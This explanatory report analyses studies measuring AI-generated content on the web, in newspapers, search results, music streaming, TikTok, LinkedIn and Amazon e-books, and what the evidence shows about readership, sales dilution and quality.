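AI-generated text makes up a smaller share of newspaper articles than the half reported for new articles overall. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram's commercial detector to check 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing, about 9% in all. The total was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and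 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic, and some newspaper owners openly automate them.

Large newspapers generally use little AI, but the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were an exception. The detector flagged 4.5% of their opinion articles, many of them by prominent guests, but only 0.7% of their news articles. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles from across the newspapers and found only seven that disclosed the use of AI. They also found that articles labelled AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims. This may partly reflect understaffing, since newspapers without enough staff to write their own articles probably also lack the staff to check them.

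### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Pages or articles | What counts as AI | Corrected for error | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's launch | Written or substantially edited | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Yes | 24% |
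| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated | No | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Wholly or partly generated | No | 9% |

The AI-written share is lower for the whole sample than for recent pages mostly because the sample includes pages published before ChatGPT's launch. If Open Pangram flags 35% of the pages published since the launch and 1% of older ones, it will flag 10% of the whole sample when newer pages make up about 26% of it. The pages with dates are probably mostly articles and blog posts, so newer pages may well make up more than 26% of the sample, with less than 35% of them AI-written.

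Different dates also largely explain the gap between 35% and 50%. The Pew figure covers everything since November 2022, including the early months when AI articles were uncommon, while Graphite's covers a single recent quarter. If the AI share in Graphite's data averaged about 20% in the first year, 43% in the second and 50% since, and publishers released articles at a steady rate, the average for the whole period would be about 40%.

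Both figures are much higher than the 9% for newspapers because Graphite's articles can come from any site, and many companies publish articles mainly to attract visitors from search engines. Whether an article is written with AI evidently depends more on who publishes it than on whether it is new.

The distinction between edited and fully generated text does not explain why the figures differ. Graphite has the narrowest definition but the highest share, and including lightly edited articles would raise that share further. Correcting for error also explains little of the gap, since it raised Pew's 10% to only about 13% in the example above.

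The disagreement is larger for English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. Their English figure is more than three times Pew's 10%, although both studies used the Open Pangram detector on snapshots taken only a month apart. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues isolated the main text of each page and dropped pages with too little of it. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew gave the detector all the text on a page, and menus and cookie notices can easily cause it to miss an AI-written paragraph. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they hadn't prepared the text this way, Open Pangram would flag 13–19% of English pages. They believe this accounts for Pew's result, but 10% is still below that range. The two studies also used different thresholds, which may explain the rest of the gap, but nobody has run both methods on the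 same pages to check.

The figures for other languages are the least reliable. *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, which describes Pangram's Open Pangram detector, lists English as its only language, and the detector caught just 36% of AI texts in a test with other languages. American newspapers show the opposite pattern to the web as a whole. The commercial detector flagged 8.0% of their articles in English and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Russell and colleagues suspected that machine translation might be misleading the detector, but when they translated 300 English articles, the AI scores usually went down. Small bilingual newsrooms in the United States may rely on AI more than publishers in Spain or Japan do, but the newspaper study cannot test that, and the web study combines all the other languages.

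### Why the stock can grow faster while the flow stays level

Visokay and colleagues report that AI's share of all pages is growing faster than before, while Graphite reports that its share of new articles has hardly changed since early 2025. Both can be true if the number of new pages is rising.

Suppose the web starts with 1,000 human-written pages, and AI writes half of all new ones. If 100 pages are added in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, AI's share of all pages rises from 0% to 4.5%, then 11.5%, then 20.6%. The yearly gains grow even though AI's share of new pages stays at half. If only 100 pages are added each year, the gains shrink from 4.5 percentage points to 3.8 and then 3.2.

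Common Crawl's own counts show little sign of a surge in new pages. *August 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) reports 675 million addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, out of 2.44 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 700 million out of 2.14 billion. The comparison is rough, because an address new to Common Crawl may be years old.

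A more likely explanation is that AI is spreading to pages that Graphite does not count, such as product descriptions and the home pages of small firms. Owners can also rewrite old pages with AI, which raises the AI share of existing pages without adding new articles.

Measurement error could also explain part of the acceleration. Pages that mix English with another language make up a quarter of the total, and the growth in their AI share rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year. This accounts for about 1.6 points of the 3.6-point increase in overall growth, and these are the pages on which Open Pangram raised so many false alarms before 2022. But growth on English-only pages also sped up, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. The Pew study found an acceleration too, without any statistical model. The flagged share of .com pages rose by 1.7 points between early 2024 and early 2025, and by 3.9 points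 in the following year. The acceleration is therefore probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

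## How much AI-generated material reaches an audience

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages contain AI text, but readers don't see a random sample of pages. Before a new article reaches a reader, a search engine must find it, add it to its index (the stored copy of the web that it searches), and rank it near the top for some query. Somebody must then click on the article and stay long enough to read it. Music services and video apps work similarly, except that the publisher uploads the item directly and a recommendation often replaces the search.

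AI's share of material can change at every step between publication and the audience. In a hypothetical example, half of new articles are AI-generated, and an AI article is half as likely as a human one to enter a search index and, once indexed, half as likely to rank well. The ratio of AI to human articles falls from 1:1 to 1:4, so AI articles make up 20% of those that rank well. If their headlines then attract twice as many clicks, the ratio of visits is 1:2, and AI's share of visits is 33%. Most real figures cover only one step, usually ranking, plays or purchases, and don't measure the time people spend on the material.

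### Search results

The marketing firm Graphite, which found that half of new English articles are mostly AI-generated, also studied how often such articles appear in Google results. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, it collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search phrases in ten categories in June 2025 and kept the English articles and listicles. A commercial detector, Surfer, scored each article in 500-word chunks. By this measure, AI had generated 14% of the articles and people had written the rest. The AI share was only 7% among first-place results and rose above the average after tenth place. It was 18% among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited in their answers.

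AI articles make up 50% of new articles but 14% of those in Google's search results. This gap doesn't show that Google removes most of them, because search results include articles of any age, many of them older than ChatGPT. Estimates of AI's share of all English pages run from 10% to 33%, so 14% may be no lower than its share of the pages Google could have shown.

The order of the results is better evidence. If Google's ranking were unrelated to AI use, about 14% of the articles in every position would be AI-generated, but the share in first place is half that. For search phrases that had both human and AI-generated articles, Graphite also picked one of each at random and found that the human one tended to rank higher. It reports a p-value of less than one in a million for this difference, but not how many places higher the human articles ranked.

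The detector, Surfer, wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the estimated AI share from 14% to about 10% overall and from 7% to about 3% in first place, which widens the relative gap between the two.

Still, none of this shows that Google recognises AI text or ranks it lower. Older articles have had years to collect links from other sites, and the oldest were all written by people. Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text is least common on the best-connected sites, which would tend to rank well whoever wrote their articles. A fairer test would compare articles of the same age on the same site. The study also leaves out AI drafts that people have edited heavily, which Graphite thinks may do better.

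The results also varied by subject. The detector was highly confident that AI had generated 14.1% of the articles about productivity and 13.3% of those about cryptocurrency, but only 4.7% of news articles and 4.5% of those about food.

### Songs and 3D models

The gap between supply and use is wider in music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. It received 10,000 a day in January 2025. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) states that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% for the whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays.

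The small audience for AI music on Deezer is poor evidence that listeners dislike it, because Deezer keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer says this is why so few people hear them. Apple Music's figures are similar. Its head, Oliver Schusser, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-generated but that they get less than 0.5% of listening (AppleInsider, *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*).

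Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of plays also exaggerates the difference between AI and human music. All uploads are new, but people spend much of their listening time on music from earlier years, and most new songs by human musicians get few plays too. The useful comparison would be between plays of new AI tracks and plays of new human ones.

AI tracks' share of plays on Deezer may also be growing faster than their share of uploads. In late 2025, they made up 34% of uploads and about 0.5% of plays, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Since then, their share of plays has at least doubled, while their share of uploads has risen by about half.

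AI-generated music can reach many people even if it accounts for a small share of plays. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups may differ, but if the newcomers are typical, at least 31% of users have an AI track without knowing it. One track among several hundred is a small amount, but these listeners didn't filter it out themselves.

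From June 2025 to May 2026, AI-made models were 17.6% of uploads to the 3D-model marketplace CGTrader, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue, according to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026). The average purchase of an AI model therefore brought in about 40% as much as the average purchase of a human-made one. In a survey of customers, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well.

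Again, though, uploads are new, while buyers can choose from the whole catalogue. CGTrader reports that listings grew by 18.5%. If that figure covers the whole catalogue, the year's AI uploads make up only about 2.7% of all listings, so AI models would account for roughly 2.6% of purchases even if buyers didn't care how a model was made. The lower revenue and the survey are better signs that they do care. AI's share of purchases also rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year, which CGTrader attributes to price.

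Few readers get proof that an article is wrong as quickly as buyers can discover that a 3D model is faulty. Buyers can inspect previews and technical specifications before they pay, and a badly made file for 3D printing fails as soon as someone tries to print it.

Evidence from other marketplaces is mixed. In *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, Rogelberg (2026) describes research on smartphone apps by Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis. Zhang estimates that AI coding agents had increased the number of apps by about 160% by April 2026, compared with two years earlier, but fewer apps had more than ten reviews. The results are not causal, and newer apps may have had less time to collect reviews. Rogelberg also mentions a Stanford study in which people using a marketplace with both human-made and AI-generated art tended to favour the AI-generated pieces.

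### Social media feeds

AI-generated videos seem to do much better on TikTok than on YouTube. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and scrolled through the first 500 videos in the "For You" feed, which TikTok chooses for each user. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, with data from May 2026, counts 294 of them (59%) as AI slop. In the same test with a new YouTube account, Kapwing counted 104 out of 500 (21%). Kapwing also judged a separate sample of 10,742 TikTok videos from popular hashtag pages, which is not included in the 59%.

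Kapwing judged the videos by hand, counting as slop any that obviously used AI-generated visuals and any low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voiceover. This definition would include a careful, accurate AI animation but exclude an AI video realistic enough to fool the judges. The 59% is therefore closer to the share of recognisable AI videos than of bad ones. Kapwing does not report whether a second person would have classified the videos the same way.

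A new account shows what TikTok offers every user at the start, when it knows almost nothing about them. It cannot show what regular users see because, as *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) explains, the feed depends on a user's past and current activity. Even the first 500 videos are not a neutral sample, because the feed begins to adapt while the tester is scrolling. If Kapwing's tester paused over suspicious videos to judge whether they were AI-made, TikTok could have treated the pauses as interest and served more of the same.

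Academic researchers take more precautions. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used 25 test accounts and collected lists of recommended videos without playing any, so that measuring would not change the recommendations. Results from such tests can still be hard to reproduce and soon out of date, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). Kapwing used only one account on each platform, so the threefold gap it found between TikTok and YouTube could easily be much larger or smaller for other new users.

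*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used the AI detector Open Pangram to score 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, written between June 2025 and February 2026. Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher on the detector's 0-to-1 scale was associated with 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments combined).

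This effect is small. The middle half of the posts scored between 0.41 and 0.59. A score at the top of that range was associated with about 2.7% more engagement than one at the bottom, or two extra reactions on a typical post with 76 reactions and comments.

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time, comparing the first half of each author's posting period with the second. Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. Those whose scores fell by at least that much got 6.4% less engagement but also posted 4.5% more often. AI is therefore linked more consistently to engagement than to output.

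Neither comparison shows that AI caused the change, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An author who badly wants a post to succeed may put more work into it and also ask a chatbot to improve it. Ten features of the posts, mainly their greater length and smaller number of links, account for 92% of the association with engagement. AI could help by leading people to write longer posts. But if people write longer posts when they have more to say, and also tend to use AI for those posts, AI may contribute nothing. The detector's score is also a rough measure of AI use. LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.39, compared with 0.50 recently, so much of the score must reflect style.

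Links matter for information quality because they let readers check claims. Among LinkedIn authors, the fifth with the highest AI scores included a link in 12% of their posts, compared with 33% for the fifth with the lowest scores. Posts with a link got 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts. Whatever the cause, this gives authors who want more reactions some reason to leave out their sources.

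### Why volume pays

The tracks that hardly anyone hears can still be profitable. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool of revenue. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that they divide this pool according to how much people play each track.

In a hypothetical month, a music streaming service has a fixed pool of $1 million to share and its users play 250 million tracks, so each play earns 0.4 cents. Somebody then uploads 10,000 AI-generated songs at a cost of 5 cents each, and each song gets 100 plays. Each song earns only about 40 cents, but together they earn almost $4,000, for a profit of nearly $3,500. A musician with one song would need about a million plays to earn as much. The AI-generated songs get 0.4% of all plays, and the money they earn comes out of what everyone else would have received.

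Uploaders can use bots to fake plays. A million bot plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a hundred plays each of 10,000 songs might not, and AI has made it cheap to produce 10,000 songs. This is probably why fraud is so common among AI tracks on Deezer. The scheme fails if Deezer detects it, because the service removes fraudulent plays before it divides the money.

Video platforms reward volume too. TikTok's programme for paying creators requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. An account could reach that with one popular video, or with a thousand that get a hundred views each. Before AI tools, one person could not feasibly make a thousand videos a month. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes thousands of people who use these tools to make "scary ocean" clips, recycled Reddit posts and ChatGPT-generated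 fun facts, and a trade that sells them templates, accounts and advice on going viral.

People who make these videos lose little if most of them fail, and they can't tell in advance which will succeed, so they have little reason to improve any one of them. Someone who spends a week on a video has to care whether it is good.

### Where ranking holds AI material back

Ranking seems to hold AI material back most where success depends on a reputation that takes time to build, as it probably does in Google's results, or where the platform has decided to exclude AI material, as Deezer has. Paying customers have a similar effect on CGTrader, where 3D models with a quality rating of 7 or more earn 65% of the revenue.

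Feeds show people new videos even when the maker has no reputation yet, and the videos start playing before viewers choose them. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* reports that Facebook's vice-president of product has said the company treats slop the same way as human-made content. Likes and shares then determine how far a video spreads, and people may share one because it is ridiculous.

The evidence that feeds promote AI material is weaker than the evidence that other systems hold it back. To tell whether TikTok promotes it, we would need to compare AI's share of the feed with its share of uploads. If 59% of both new uploads and the feed were AI-generated, TikTok would not be favouring AI material. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but we can't calculate AI's share of uploads from that figure without the total number of uploads.

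On the TikTok hashtag pages that Kapwing checked, recognisable AI videos made up 1.3% of videos about fashion, 33.8% of those about health and 57.4% of those for children. Some of this variation must reflect what people upload, since cartoons are easy to generate. AI videos were still most common among those for children, the audience least able to judge them.

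## What happened to the market for books

Books allow a fuller test than songs or videos because an outsider can count the new releases on Amazon, see how many people have rated each one, and sometimes obtain sales records. Amazon sells about two thirds of the world's e-books, and its self-publishing service lists new ones at almost no cost and without an editor's approval.

*‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts Amazon's upload limit at three titles a day, while *AI-Assisted Writing* (Krass) puts it at ten a week. Even the lower limit lets one person publish 520 books a year. Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT, some of which have not yet sold a copy.

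### How many more books

Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for new English-language e-books in each of 30 categories, month by month. They found about 100,000 releases a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 in the busiest months by late 2025. Annual releases rose 2.4-fold, from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025. Growth varied widely by category. Travel had nine times as many releases in its peak month of 2025 as in its peak month of 2022, while education and teaching had slightly fewer.

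Other counts show less growth. According to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), Amazon told the *New York Times* that its internal metrics did not show a tripling, but declined to share them. Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) reports that self-published titles increased by 43.5% between 2022 and 2025 and traditionally published ones by 10%. That count relies on ISBNs, which many people who publish only on Amazon never get, so it probably misses many of the books that matter here.

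Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram's commercial AI detector and counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in the preview. The AI share of releases was 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

Subtracting the AI books implied by these shares leaves about 1.35 million books in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million in 2022. AI books therefore account for about nine tenths of the growth in releases since 2022. The number of remaining books would probably have varied more if the detector had been badly wrong.

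### How much people read them

Reimers and Waldfogel do not have sales figures for these books, so they use the number of customer ratings to measure how widely people read each one. In an older set of Amazon e-books, the correlation between ratings and sales (both on a logarithmic scale) reached 0.6 about seven months after release. New books have had less time to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how many each will have after six years.

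By this measure, AI books get 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their average star rating is 0.2 lower. Both gaps narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

AI books have fewer readers mostly because newer and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight small subcategories. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for established authors, and the more successful established authors used it less. In 2025, AI books in these subcategories got 78% fewer ratings than other books, but only 29% fewer than other books by the same author. Even the 29% may overstate AI's effect, since authors may use it mostly for the books they care least about.

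Books without AI text were about as numerous and as widely read as before. AI added many books that almost nobody reads and a smaller number with a modest readership, so readers' choice improved only among books ranked below the 200 most-read releases in each category and month.

### What the extra books are worth to readers

Economists measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would have paid for something and the price. Someone who would have paid $8 for a novel and gets it for $5 has a surplus of $3.

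Nobody can directly observe a reader's surplus, which is the most they would pay for a book minus its price. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore infer each book's appeal from how many people read it, then calculate how much surplus readers would lose if the AI books disappeared. Readers lose less if they can switch to a similar book. The calculation represents how closely books substitute for each other with a number between 0 and 1, called σ, which is set to 0.443 based on the pair's earlier research. By this calculation, AI books raised the surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

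When new releases are a small part of everything people could spend their money on, the model's result is close to:

gain = (1 − f)^−(1 − σ) − 1

Here f is the AI books' share of the year's readership. A gain of 7.2% implies that f is about 12%, even though AI books were more than half of the releases in 2025. With f at 12%, the gain is 9.8% if σ is 0.25 and 3.2% if σ is 0.75, which matches the range Reimers and Waldfogel report.

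The gain in the formula can also never be negative. Any book with a reader adds to the surplus, and an unread book takes nothing away, because the model leaves out the effort of searching. Conversable Economist calls the gain modest, provided people can ignore the low-quality books "at low cost". If new books give a reader $100 of surplus a year, a gain of 7.2% is worth about $7, or 21 minutes at $20 an hour. Spending two extra minutes a month avoiding bad books would cancel it.

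The estimate has also changed a lot between versions of the paper. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought that language models could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. They had not yet used an AI detector and instead compared books released before and after language models arrived, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which publishes the paper, summarised another set of estimates in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). If the number of books had stayed the same while their average quality fell, surplus would have dropped by 13%. With the actual increase in releases, it rose by about 5%. The 7.2% figure comes from the May 2026 version and is the first of these estimates to separate AI books from the rest.

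The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), replaces "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which is more accurate because a widely read book can be bad. The abstract no longer gives a percentage and describes surplus as rising "only modestly". In May, the abstract stated that AI had not displaced established authors. It now states that they have released more books while their output without AI has stayed stable, which means that their additional books contain AI text.

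### Sales of genre fiction

Ratings measure sales only indirectly and don't measure authors' income. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and three colleagues used sales records instead. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily figures covering about 95% of the e-books sold on Amazon. They sampled 14,419 self-published romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and ran the full text of each through Pangram, chapter by chapter. They classed a novel as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages.

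These novels were 20% of the sample but accounted for 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue from pre-orders to 90 days after release. They made up only 10% of the books in the top 5% by sales, though a few did very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in a year, for $643,000. Publishing in bulk can pay much less per title. Krass cites an author known as Coral Hart, who used chatbots to publish 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per title.

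The share of sales going to novels with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, which equals their share of titles. AI text is more common in recent releases, and novels usually sell best when they are new, so a novel with AI text may still sell less well than a human-written novel of the same age.

### Why the AI shares differ

The two studies used the same company's detector, yet one found AI text in 53% of new books and the other in 20%. They were measuring different things:

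| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | E-books in all categories | Self-published genre fiction |
| Unsold books | Included | Mostly excluded |
| Text checked | 1,000-word preview | Whole book |
| What counts as AI | Any AI text | More than 25% of passages |
| Release dates | 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| AI share | 53% | 20% |

The two estimates differ mainly because of their thresholds and dates. Another 17% of the novels had some AI text but no more than 25%, so 37% had at least some. Reimers and Waldfogel's figure, averaged over all releases from 2023 to 2025, is about 40%. These figures are almost the same, partly by luck, because the remaining differences between the studies have opposite effects.

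Chakrabarty and colleagues left out novels that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers, which removed books with practically no sales, among which AI books are common. Fiction also has a lower AI share than subjects such as travel and computing. Both differences lower the AI share in the sales study. Checking the whole book raises the share, because a single flagged passage is enough for a book to count. If a detector wrongly flags 0.04% of passages, independently of each other, and a novel has 250 passages, nearly 10% of novels written entirely by humans will have at least one flagged.

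### Do AI books dilute everyone's sales?

Dilution is a fall in the attention or revenue each work earns because the number of works grows faster than the audience's time and money. As evidence of dilution, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that their sample's quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while the number of novels selling at least one copy a quarter rose 19.2-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by 54%.

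Most of these numbers reflect how Chakrabarty and colleagues drew the sample. It contains nothing published before January 2023, so it starts with no books and grows every quarter. Suppose that 100 novels come out every quarter, and that each sells 10 copies in its first quarter and one copy in every quarter after that. By the thirteenth quarter, there are 1,300 novels instead of 100, but quarterly sales have only risen from 1,000 copies to 2,200. Sales per novel have fallen by 83%, even though each novel has sold as well as the ones before it.

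The multiples suggest that releases sped up, since the actual catalogue grew 38.3-fold over those thirteen quarters and a constant release rate would have produced only 13-fold growth. But they are not evidence that novels earn less than they used to. Rogelberg presents them as showing lower revenue "per book sold". If that means per copy, it is also wrong, because revenue grew faster than the 7.3-fold increase in copies sold, raising revenue per copy by about a fifth.

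Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared what novels earned from pre-orders and in their first 90 days on sale. This is a better test because it gives older and newer novels the same amount of time to sell. Novels from 2025 earned less on average than novels from 2023 in six of the eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, revenue fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI books do not fully explain the decline.

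The rule that excluded unsuccessful books does not explain the decline either. A novel from early 2023 had more than three years to reach the top 1.5 million, while one from late 2025 had about six months. The 2025 group should therefore contain fewer slow starters, which would raise its average, so the true decline may be somewhat larger than measured.

Revenue per novel seems to have fallen, but AI may not be the cause. Revenue rose in 2024 for both human and AI novels, while AI text was spreading fast. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is unlikely because human-written fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, the genre where AI arrived last and spread least, earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. That increase is consistent with dilution, but also with a fashion for fantasy, and a single genre isn't enough to distinguish between them.

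The other comparisons are weaker. Novels without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the least AI, and about 63% in those with the most. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because novels with AI text take more places when there are more of them, even if each is no more popular. The rankings also include only sampled novels. The sample has about 450 science-fiction novels spread over 39 months, so almost any sampled science-fiction novel could have made the top 25 early in 2023.

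In genres where more of the novels belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, human novels' lead over AI novels in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller. This result is plausible because a subscriber who tries an unknown author risks only time, but it comes from a handful of genres that differ in many other ways.

Novels with substantial AI text earned 11.3% of the revenue in the sample. If all of that money had gone to the remaining novels instead, they would have earned about 13% more, which is a rough upper limit on their direct losses. By mid-2026, when AI novels had about 20% of sales, the same calculation gives 25%. The real loss is smaller if some buyers would otherwise have bought an older book or nothing, but it could be larger if the competition also lowers prices or makes human novels harder to find.

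Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that human-written books kept their readers and the finding of dilution can both be true, though they seem to conflict. This is partly because the first covers all kinds of books and the second only genre fiction. They also use different averages. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithms of the ratings, which mostly reflects ordinary books, while total revenue divided by the number of novels depends heavily on a few bestsellers. If the biggest human hits of 2025 were smaller than those of 2023, average revenue would fall even if the typical novel did as well as ever.

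### Harm to authors and harm to readers

Lower revenue per novel hurts authors only if they don't make up for it by publishing more. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors have released more books since 2024. For example, an author who goes from publishing one novel a year that earns $10,000 to two that earn $6,000 each makes 40% less per novel but 20% more overall, although the second novel also takes work. Settling the question would require tracking the total income of the same human authors over several years, which neither study does.

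Individual authors report losses. According to The Week's *When bots write books*, Jess Michaels, who has published 117 historical romances since 1999, said that a steep fall in sales and a rapid rise in AI imitators had made her consider giving up. One author's sales can fall for many reasons, but writers who depend on a recognisable formula seem the most exposed, because a model can imitate the formula and the readers always want another book.

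Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that lesser-known authors may also disappear from Amazon's lists of related books, because so many AI titles match the same search terms. This could do more damage than direct competition for sales, but his study cannot test it, since Amazon does not publish which books it recommends to whom.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, Judge Vince Chhabria thought market dilution could decide whether such training is fair use, but the plaintiffs had not provided evidence of it. They would need to show lost sales, whatever readers thought of the AI books.

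Readers' interests differ from authors'. Someone who buys an AI-generated thriller instead of a human-written one and enjoys it has lost nothing, even though a human author has lost a sale. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers might benefit from lower prices and more variety, but they don't reach a conclusion about the overall effect.

But the buyer may not have known whether the book was AI-generated. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not tell customers, and none of the 14,419 novels had a statement about whether it contained any. A sale therefore shows that the title, cover and sample were attractive, and in Reimers and Waldfogel's model it counts as a benefit even if the buyer gave up after ten pages. Star ratings only partly correct for this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and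 found that 4.4% complained of AI authorship. The book with the most such complaints still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews made them.

Dibia measured suspicion, which can be mistaken, and bestsellers are not typical of self-published books. But some of the evidence was fairly concrete. Reviewers of gardening books pointed to AI-generated pictures and authors who did not seem to exist.

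Most of the growth in releases was in non-fiction, where a disappointing book can do more than waste the reader's time. Detected AI text was most common in travel books. A tourist can give a guidebook five stars for its clear layout before discovering that the ferry it recommends stopped running years ago.

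## Accuracy, variety and reuse by search engines and new models

Star ratings and sales are weak evidence of accuracy. Researchers have to check the claims in AI text to find out whether it is less accurate, and compare many texts to find out whether it is more repetitive. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to do both for the web as a whole in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*.

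### Six common beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues sampled web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with at most one from any site, and kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words. They used Pangram's commercial detector to estimate how much of each month's text AI had written or helped to write.

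They then took six beliefs from online discussions of AI text, chose a measure for each, and calculated it for 33 monthly samples. If a belief is right, its measure should change with AI's share of the text. They also asked 853 American adults whether they held these beliefs, and about 300 answered on each one.

| Belief about the spread of AI text | Monthly measure | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI's share |
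|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 61% | 0.47 |
| False information becomes more frequent | Share of checked claims that evidence refuted | 75% | −0.19 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages that software classed as positive | 72% | 0.56 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | 70% | −0.12 |
| Texts get longer and say less | How far a compression program can shrink the text | 61% | −0.02 |
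| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 83% | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Only the results for ideas and cheerfulness are statistically significant, although most adults agreed with all six statements. (The 75% is doubtful, because the published shares for that question add up to 110%.)

AI pages narrow the range of ideas only slightly. To compare meanings, software converts each page into a list of 384 numbers, so that pages about similar things get similar lists. Two identical pages get a similarity score of 1. AI pages averaged 0.070 with one another, about a third higher than the 0.053 average among other pages. Both averages are close to zero because two random web pages rarely have anything in common. If AI pages are no closer to human pages than human pages are to each other, an AI share of 35% would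 raise the sample's average similarity by only about 4%.

Neither significant result shows that AI caused the change. AI's share rose over most of the period, so anything else that rose steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it too. Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids that problem, but the two groups may come from different kinds of site. The AI pages scored twice as high for positive sentiment, but a candle shop's website would be cheerful whoever wrote it, and the shop may also be more likely than a local newspaper to use a chatbot. One version of the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), states that more AI text seems to "bring about" a fall in diversity. The paper itself uses "correlate", which is more accurate.

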